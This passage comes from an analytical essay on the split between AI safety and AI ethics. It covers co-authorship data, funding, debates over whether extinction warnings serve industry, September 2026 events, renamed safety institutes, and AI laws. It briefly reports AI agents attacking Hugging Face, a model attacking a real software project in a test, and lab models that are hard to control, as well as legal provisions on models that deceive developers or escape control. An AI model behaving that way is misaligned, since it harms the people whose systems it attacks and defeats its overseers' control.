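Roytburg and Miller's main interest was in who works with whom. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and for ethics the figure was 68.2%. Their overall figure of 83% seems to follow from these two, since for every collaboration across the divide there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics:

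(2.8 + 2.1) / (2.8 + 2.1 + 1) ≈ 83%

If the same researchers had paired off at random, the figure would have been about 51%, so the separation is real. But the calculation is valid only if every collaboration falls into one of these three groups, and about half the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left them out or to have assigned each of them to one field.

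A looser measure gives a milder result. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher could be linked through a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later found a similar divide in references, with 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referring to the other field.

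*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes one side of this divide as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, that grew out of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. Its members sustain it through online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, decides to work on reducing AI risk, and takes a job building language models. In their example, she reads papers on the community's forums in the evenings, and people with her background are soon advising governments.

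This is a convincing description of how ideas spread from a few philosophers to companies and ministries, but the 2,182 safety papers include work by many researchers outside this community. A student who has never read Bostrom can publish a new jailbreak because jailbreaks are interesting and conferences accept papers about them. The community also publishes much of its work outside conferences. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, argues that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

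AI ethics may also be an epistemic community, since it has its own shared values, methods and conferences. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study it in depth, so their account can't show that safety researchers are unusually closed.

### Money

Funding for work on catastrophic risk has grown quickly from a small base. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, added a lot of money before his exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

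Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, publishes the best recent overview of AI safety funding, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which it last updated on 1 November 2026. The bulletin describes its numbers as often being best guesses. It reports that Longview, which directs other donors' money, moved over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure and over six times the estimate for the entire field in 2017. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million.

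Adding these figures up would count some money twice. FAR.AI, a research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had received that much in commitments during 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was one of the donors, so some dollars appear both as a gift and as income. A larger problem is that the bulletin's compilers don't know how much Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spent on AI safety through unpublished grants. It reportedly gave away about $1 billion across all causes in 2025.

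Funding for ethics is even harder to interpret. The $200 million from foundations that Kamala Harris announced in 2023 was for causes such as workers' rights, which involve much more than research. The Ford Foundation's grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was about $440,000 a year, which is tiny compared with FAR.AI's commitments, but that grant isn't necessarily the League's whole income. Companies may spend more than any of these donors. In a survey by McKinsey and the AI Index, 22% of firms with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $50 million or more on "responsible AI", a label that covers fairness, privacy and security. These figures are not enough to calculate a ratio of funding between the two fields, though philanthropic money for catastrophic risk has clearly increased.

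More money for safety means less for ethics only if the donors would otherwise have funded ethics. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*, a forum post, estimates that 86% of the $34 million the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025 (about $29 million) went to AI and another 7% went to biological risks. If the fund had given less to AI, it might well have spent more on preventing pandemics. Real competition is more likely at a university or a government research agency, where committees could fund either a fairness project or an alignment project from the same budget.

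### At whose expense?

Safety's share of computer science papers grew mostly at the expense of topics other than ethics. Between the 2021–24 average and 2025, safety's share of accepted papers rose by 4.3 percentage points, while ethics' share fell by 0.4 points. Even if all of that loss went to safety, it would explain less than a tenth of safety's gain. The share of papers about neither topic fell from 91.6% to 87.6%.

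This doesn't show what would have happened without the surge. Perhaps ethics would have reached 8% of papers in 2025 if so many students who wanted to make AI less harmful hadn't chosen safety. One way to find out would be to track whether individual researchers who used to publish on fairness now publish on jailbreaks. Roytburg and Miller's data could help because they include many authors who used keywords from both fields, but the published figures don't show which field's keywords each author used first. The low rate of collaboration between the fields is some evidence against a mass migration, since people who change subject often keep some of their old co-authors.

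Attention to fairness can also decline for reasons unrelated to extinction. Silva and Oduro themselves mention the political attacks on work associated with diversity, equity and inclusion. In the McKinsey survey, which covered businesses outside China, the share of organisations actively working to reduce risks to equity and fairness fell from 29% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The largest increases were for inaccuracy, from 55% to 71%, and cybersecurity, from 53% to 61%. The managers surveyed were probably more worried about chatbots giving customers wrong answers than about AI taking control from humans.

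## Are the warnings commercially or politically motivated?

The charities that fund safety research give out tens of millions of dollars a year. AI companies stand to gain or lose far more depending on what customers and governments believe about AI, and their executives have issued some of the most alarming warnings. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, both suspect that these warnings serve the companies, but they disagree about how. Kayser-Bril thinks talk of extinction keeps regulators away, while Sacks thinks the companies want regulation because it would hurt their competitors.

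### Big Tobacco in reverse

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met to discuss the scientific evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research rather than attack the evidence directly. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, says that other industries copied this method, and that AI executives have now reversed it by talking about the harm that future products might do instead of casting doubt on the harm their products do today.

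Kayser-Bril's explanation starts in early 2023, when European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. He argues that warnings about the end of civilisation made those problems look small, and made it seem that only the people who had built such powerful systems could control them. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of the Statement on AI Risk. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up, and within months, Kayser-Bril says, she was pushing to weaken the Act. He also notes that Musk and the other executives who called for a pause in March 2023 did not pause.

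The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but ChatGPT had also just appeared and could have changed politicians' minds on its own. He also attributes the Statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were only two of its signatories, and others, such as Bengio, had no AI company to protect. He concedes that the executives probably never held a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza, and more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. That is easier to believe than a plot, but harder to check because it need not have left any records.

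A simpler version of the suspicion is that the warnings help sell AI products. A customer who hears that a model might take over the world may conclude that it is capable enough to do his accounts. The blogger Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that "it is called 'existential risk'". This strategy works only if the warnings attract more customers and investors than they frighten away.

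### Rules that hurt rivals more

Regulatory capture happens when regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves. In August 2026 Sacks described how he thought AI companies would do it. According to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), he warned of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", after the private body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. In his account, the industry would begin with voluntary standards, which would later become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage. (Anyone can download an open model, so its developer can't easily control what users do with it.)

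The cost of compliance could also favour large companies. Suppose testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is

20 million / 20 billion = 0.1%

of its income. For a start-up with revenue of $40 million, it is 50%. The large company loses a little money directly, but gains if the start-up gives up. Sacks made a related point in December 2025, when he told Bloomberg that fifty different sets of state rules would be hard on small companies, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025) reports.

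This mechanism depends on how legislators write the rule. If the rule exempts everyone except the few largest developers, the companies that asked for it bear the whole cost. Evidence for or against capture therefore includes who is exempt and whether the companies lobbied against the exemption.

### What would count as evidence

| Suspected purpose | What has to be true | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
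|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Fear attracts more buyers and investors than it repels | Staff are calm in private | Staff are just as alarmed in private |
| Diverting regulators | Rules about future dangers cost less than rules about present harms | Companies warn of extinction while fighting liability for current products | Companies support binding rules on current products |
| Capture | The rules cost rivals more than the companies that ask for them | Companies lobby against exemptions for small firms | Companies support rules that apply only to the largest developers |

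If OpenAI supports compulsory audits, that counts against Kayser-Bril's theory and in favour of Sacks's. Someone who holds both theories and switches between them as needed can treat anything a company does as proof of bad faith, reading opposition to a rule as greed and support for it as a plot against competitors. To avoid this, a critic has to say beforehand what an honest company would do differently.

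### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake, but thought it was too weak for the pressure the companies were under. He also thought that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Coxon had anticipated suspicion about his motives, and wrote that his fears were not a "marketing stunt".

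Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his estimate of more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". On Thursday, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about extinction, and he said, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He worried about losing the AI race to China.

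In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He also wanted the government to exempt safety talks between competitors from antitrust law, which restricts agreements among rival companies. Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's support for regulation had already led to accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

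Sacks replied that the companies should slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes him as telling them that they wanted to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to any approval process that would replace product liability, which lets people sue a company for harm its product causes.

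On Monday 14 September Trump published six posts on the subject. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his claim that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's onstage interview, and the two agreed that people were far too alarmed.

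Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He still wanted the United States to adopt some standards for transparency and audits, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. He also agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that companies should be liable for unsafe models. He disliked being asked for legal favours in exchange for safety, which he compared to bargaining.

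David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts called the alarm a possible "psyop" connected with the coming elections and the threat from open-source AI, Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster*. By Wednesday of the following week, Sacks was suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

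On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They regard public support by the companies' executives for slowing down AI as an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

### Did anyone arrange it?

Amodei, Coxon's former boss, had reasons to write his essay in September whether or not Coxon resigned. Workers at leading AI companies had already called for a slowdown in July, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month. Sacks's suggestion is tempting because only four days separated the resignation from the essay, but it fits badly with these earlier events.

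The contents of the warnings also make poor publicity. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon told its future investors that the company was acting irresponsibly, and the head of alignment science told them that it had no plan for its hardest safety problem. A company that wanted to advertise its power could have done so without criticizing itself.

Trump's argument undermines Sacks's. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A company can't get rich, or protect itself from competition, by asking for rules that would bankrupt it. The rules could ruin some companies and enrich others, but anyone who claims this has to show which ones.

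In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argues that the AI industry shouldn't police itself, even if the concern expressed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is genuine. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Amodei proposed slowing down when Anthropic was winning the race and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. A slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead, although it could also give rivals time to catch up.

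### A cartel or a safety agreement

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), a *Washington Monthly* article, calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Whether the request is a ruse depends partly on whether companies that want to slow down need each other's cooperation. The table shows invented profits for one of two competing companies, in billions of dollars after accident costs.

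| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 11 | 3 |
| **Company races** | 12 | 10 |

Each company earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. It earns 12 instead of 11 if the rival slows down, and 10 instead of 3 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and earn 10, although both would earn 11 if they slowed down together. This is the trap Coxon described, and it is why telling each company to slow down on its own, as Sacks did, may not work even if its managers want to.

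The same table describes a price-fixing cartel if "slows down" becomes "keeps prices high" and "races" becomes "cuts prices". Each company then has a reason to cut prices unless the two can make a deal. Officials who know only that two rivals want permission to cooperate can't tell whether the deal is a safety agreement or a cartel. They would have to check whether the talks stay on testing and security or move on to prices, customers and release dates. Release dates are hard to judge because a safety agreement is meant to delay dangerous models, but cartel members also typically benefit from delaying better products.

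The subscribers' lawsuit suggests that the legal risk is real, because the plaintiffs sued the companies merely for saying similar things in public. Altman, however, had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Such guidance could clarify which conversations are lawful without exempting companies from the rest of the law.

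### The lobbying record

Companies can issue warnings for free, so their lobbying is better evidence of their motives. OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. In early June, its CEO, Sam Altman, met Republican and Democratic lawmakers to oppose proposals that would have required developers to get government approval before releasing new models (CBS News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets with lawmakers*, 2026). In September, the company supported a bill that would require outside reviewers to assess AI models for safety (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026).

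The June meetings are hard to reconcile with a plan to capture the regulator through licensing. Sacks says the large companies want an approval system, but Altman, who heads one of the largest, argued against it. The meetings fit Kayser-Bril's theory better, since Altman had signed the Statement on AI Risk and then opposed a strong measure against the risk. But support for compulsory audits in September doesn't fit a simple wish to avoid binding rules. OpenAI may just prefer rules that cost less to follow, as most companies do, or the summer's attacks may have changed some minds.

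Anthropic has asked for regulation more consistently. Amodei dates its advocacy back to his Senate testimony of July 2023, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists steps the company has taken towards them voluntarily. The federal government's hostility to Anthropic makes regulatory capture a less likely motive. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the administration had temporarily banned one of its advanced models. However, the company could still lobby Congress or wait for the next president.

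Anthropic's conduct towards its own models is mixed evidence of its sincerity. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that the company had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, so a critic can fairly ask how seriously it takes them. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei disclosed a delay in training in late November. Delays cost money when competitors release new models every few weeks, so a long delay would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than another essay.

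### What the companies write about safety

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety in public. The researchers searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 relevant results from each. They had finished collecting these 75 documents by July 2025. Two of the researchers developed a list of themes together, and one then applied it to the whole set.

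They found that the companies describe responsibility as shared with users, governments and civil society, but rarely say who will be accountable for a particular harm. Google, for instance, warned that users might place more faith in an AI system's answers "than is warranted". That is sensible advice, but it leaves open what the company owes a voter who missed a deadline because of a chatbot.

The documents also contain requests about law. Google recommended "a cautious approach for governments regarding liability for AI systems" and thought self-regulation or regulation shared with government worked best in the vast majority of cases. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible" and feared burdensome ones would discredit the effort to prevent catastrophe. The companies also supported enforceable requirements to publish risk policies and test results.

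Google's caution about liability supports Kayser-Bril, because product liability covers harms that are happening now. His claim that companies draw attention away from present harms is less well supported, since the documents discuss bias, toxic language and misinformation alongside bioweapons and deceptive AI. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about OpenAI alone, finding that the company's public language was mostly about safety and risk and did not use the vocabulary of academic and activist ethics. A company can discuss discrimination without that vocabulary, but an ethics researcher would have reason to feel ignored.

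De and colleagues interpret much of the companies' language as a way to build authority. When a company names the experts on its safety committee or invites outside researchers to collaborate, they see it as presenting itself as the natural guardian of AI. They may be right, but a company that sincerely wanted expert help would write much the same sentences, and readers can't tell the difference from public documents. De and colleagues acknowledge that their method is interpretive and that they saw no internal documents.

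### What staff say in private

Private opinions are a better test of the theory that the warnings are advertising, because they aren't addressed to the public. On 24 November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models are safe to release. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop.

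Axios found staff arguing about whether to stop training. If the warnings were only salesmanship, we would expect staff to dismiss their bosses' essays instead. The evidence isn't perfect, since people who talk to Axios know that the public may read what they say, and many of them probably own shares. Executives could also exploit a fear that their employees sincerely feel. But the evidence makes it very unlikely that the fear began as marketing.

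### Who profits from reassurance

The people who dismiss the warnings have interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down, and shares slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because investors expected weaker demand for chips and data-centre materials. Huang could therefore be expected to say the risks are overblown whether or not they are.

Other investors and founders are in a similar position. Tech billionaires persuaded Trump to retreat from an executive order on AI in May 2026, according to Kahn's (2026) *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that venture capitalists and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were delighted with the government's hands-off approach. Trump also has a political stake. Basu argues that he sees the AI boom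 as his personal achievement, and voters' opposition to data centres had become a major issue before the midterms.

Sacks is most persuasive when he says something that doesn't suit his side. In June he complained of a "moral panic" but conceded that Anthropic's Mythos model was "at the level of a cyber weapon", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. An opponent of regulation has little reason to say that unless he believes it. For the same reason, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan deserves more attention than a statement that its models are astonishingly capable.

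### Motive and truth

If someone proved that AI companies would warn of extinction whether or not it was likely, the companies' warnings would be worthless as evidence. But that proof wouldn't weaken the arguments of people such as Bengio or the evidence from the tests and incidents.

Some self-interested warnings turn out to be correct. DuPont, the largest maker of the gases called CFCs, spent years playing down the evidence that they damaged the ozone layer. In 1986 it backed international limits. Critics noticed that it was well placed to sell the substitutes, but CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer.

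Sincere people can also be wrong. Coxon gave up a career for his beliefs, which shows that he holds them but not that superintelligence is near. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who thought a growing population would exhaust the world's resources, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. All five became cheaper after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07.

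Independent audits would let governments rely less on anyone having good motives, and both OpenAI and Sacks have said they support some form of audit. Agreeing on the auditor will be harder. Sacks has already questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, and AI companies would have as much reason to object to an auditor chosen by Nvidia.

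## How the meaning of safety shapes institutions and laws

Governments could settle the argument over auditors by testing AI models themselves. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute for this purpose around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Three years later, neither institute has "safety" in its name. Later summits and the international network that connects the institutes have also dropped the word from their names.

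### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The Bletchley Park meeting was officially called the AI Safety Summit. The 28 countries that signed its declaration, including China and the United States, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also mentioned bias and privacy, but most of the summit's roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. In May 2024 South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. Its most concrete result, a promise by sixteen companies to publish frontier safety frameworks, still concerned catastrophe. These frameworks are policies that specify which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards.

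France named the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. People who had complained about Bletchley's agenda got much of what they wanted, including a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. But JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) reported that the staff of the American institute had not been invited.

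Vance objected to regulation in general, and his government refused to sign the declaration. Britain didn't sign either (Fortune, 2025), but its complaint was that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security.

India's AI Impact Summit followed in February 2026. The organisers set up seven working groups, one on "safe and trusted AI" and the others on subjects such as skills, inclusion, science and access to computing power. Catastrophic risk, which had been the main subject of a summit a little over two years earlier, was now part of one group's theme.

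Each host had its own reasons for choosing an agenda. Britain wanted to lead the world in testing dangerous models. President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and India wanted poorer countries to have more access to the technology. Critics of the Bletchley agenda may have influenced these choices, but the later hosts would probably have wanted a broader programme anyway.

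### Britain moves bias elsewhere

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would instead study "the most serious risks", including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

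In the same press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". He told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, disagreed. He said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had committed its institute to tackling a range of harms to people and society, and now risked leaving them unaddressed.

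Birtwistle is right about the institute's remit. When the government set it up in 2023, biased output and discrimination were among the things it was meant to evaluate. Kyle may still have been roughly right about its daily work, since its best-known tests had always been about weapons, hacking and ways around a model's safeguards.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. His main example was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for projects that reduce discrimination. The government launched it in 2023 with up to £400,000, while the institute's annual budget is now around $80 million. British policy on discrimination also includes equality law and regulators, but unlike the institute, the competition's winners can't examine new models before their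 release. The government no longer asks the institute, its best-equipped tester, to check whether unreleased models treat Black and white users differently.

In the letter, Kyle also used "security" to mean more than stopping criminals. He cited a report led by Bengio for the possibility that risks might come "from the models themselves", and wrote that Britain could not ignore them. Under its new name, the institute dropped bias but continued to study catastrophic risks such as loss of control, including in the July 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

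Some critics objected as much to the institute's new work as to the work it dropped. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, opposed the government institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It argued that using advanced models for national security is itself dangerous because the models are vulnerable to cyberattacks, so a policy meant to improve security could make people less safe.

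### Three names in Washington

The American institute began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to study their models' capabilities and "safety risks". Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in NIST's announcement that safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation".

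President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had aimed to protect consumers and workers as well as national security, so the repeal removed measures against both present harms and catastrophe. In February, the institute was among the targets of the administration's mass firings. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent its research partners a new agreement without the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The agreement asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

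On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a new name for the institute that kept the word "safety". Five days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a name without it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American AI with foreign AI, look for hidden vulnerabilities in rivals' systems, and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The statement does not mention discrimination or loss of control.

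Carvao (2025) called this a pivot from reducing long-term risks and being accountable to the public towards innovation, speed and global competition. That describes the priorities fairly but omits the weapons and hacking tests that the centre kept. A NIST (2026) presentation from March listed five focus areas for the centre, all concerning the adoption of AI, its security or competition with other countries. Two months later NIST gave the institute's consortium of outside partners, which had started with about 200 members, a new name, the NIST AI Consortium. NIST presented the change as necessary for carrying out Trump's AI plan, The National (2026) reported.

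The centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026, after Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department applied the new term to emails, speeches, websites and job titles, but left legal language and historical records unchanged. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes a similar effort at NASA.

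In American official usage, "super intelligence" now includes ordinary chatbots. NIST's current web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's list of tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's name suggests the danger Bostrom wrote about, but its list of tasks doesn't mention that danger.

The resources of the US centre for AI safety indicate its importance. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. More recently, officials have asked its staff to report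 informally to the White House. Some critics fear that this will let politicians soften the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and influence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

The centre hasn't stopped work altogether. Recent items on a NIST news page include a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI, and advice on handling incidents during training and testing. Both could help prevent a catastrophe.

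Work on discrimination fared worse under the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the guide didn't specifically mention misinformation. The plan also called for research on making AI systems easier to interpret and control, which many people who worry about extinction want.

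An executive order that July barred federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias, which it defined to include "diversity, equity and inclusion" and critical race theory. According to Michigan Public (2025), the order called such ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI". A few years earlier, an official trying to reduce a chatbot's bias would usually have checked whether it treated groups of people unequally. Under this order, the same official might remove instructions meant to prevent unequal treatment.

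The US administration at first cut both work on discrimination and tests for weapons and hacking risks. It later restored the tests as a matter of national security and kept some research on controlling AI, but it did not restore the work on discrimination.

The international network changed its name too. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), with nine countries and the European Union as members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities". Both the United States and the European Union can accept the word "measurement", which leaves open what the members should measure.

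### What counts as a risk in law

A government can rename an institute quickly, but a statute has to define the harm it covers. The table compares some of the main laws and one failed bill.

| Law | Harm covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including discrimination in hiring, lending and policing | Check training data for bias, keep records, allow human oversight | Act in force since August 2024; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest |
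| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
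| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, much as in SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Suicide, self-harm and sexual content involving companion chatbots | Refer users in crisis to help; remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine | In force since January 2026 |

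Suppose a hiring program rejects a million women because of their sex. The EU's high-risk rules are meant for cases like this. They would require the company that sells the program to examine its training data for bias, and the employer to have a person oversee the results. SB 53 wouldn't apply, regardless of how many women were rejected, because it covers only incidents in which an advanced model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

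Californian women still have legal protection. In October 2025, two days after the governor signed SB 53, regulations took effect that apply the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated hiring systems. California treats the problem as a civil rights issue rather than an AI safety issue, which is roughly the division of labour that Yudkowsky recommends.

If a company's agents break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the break-in is a catastrophe under SB 53 only if more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or the damage exceeds a billion dollars. The developer might still have to report a smaller incident, because the law's list of critical incidents includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A law written for catastrophes can therefore miss smaller accidents that might help people prevent them, unless its reporting rules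 are broader than its definition of harm.

The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider than California's. It includes effects on public health, security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole", so discrimination could qualify if it were widespread enough. But the law leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version, from July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether their models pose other risks, including to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide that these don't matter.

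SB 243 covers the kind of harm that critics of extinction talk want legislators to deal with. It followed reports of teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. It lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53. This difference is reasonable, because after a chatbot harms someone there is an identifiable family to compensate, while a law against catastrophe has to work before there are any victims. But it means that SB 53, the law closest to the narrow meaning of safety, gives ordinary people the least power.

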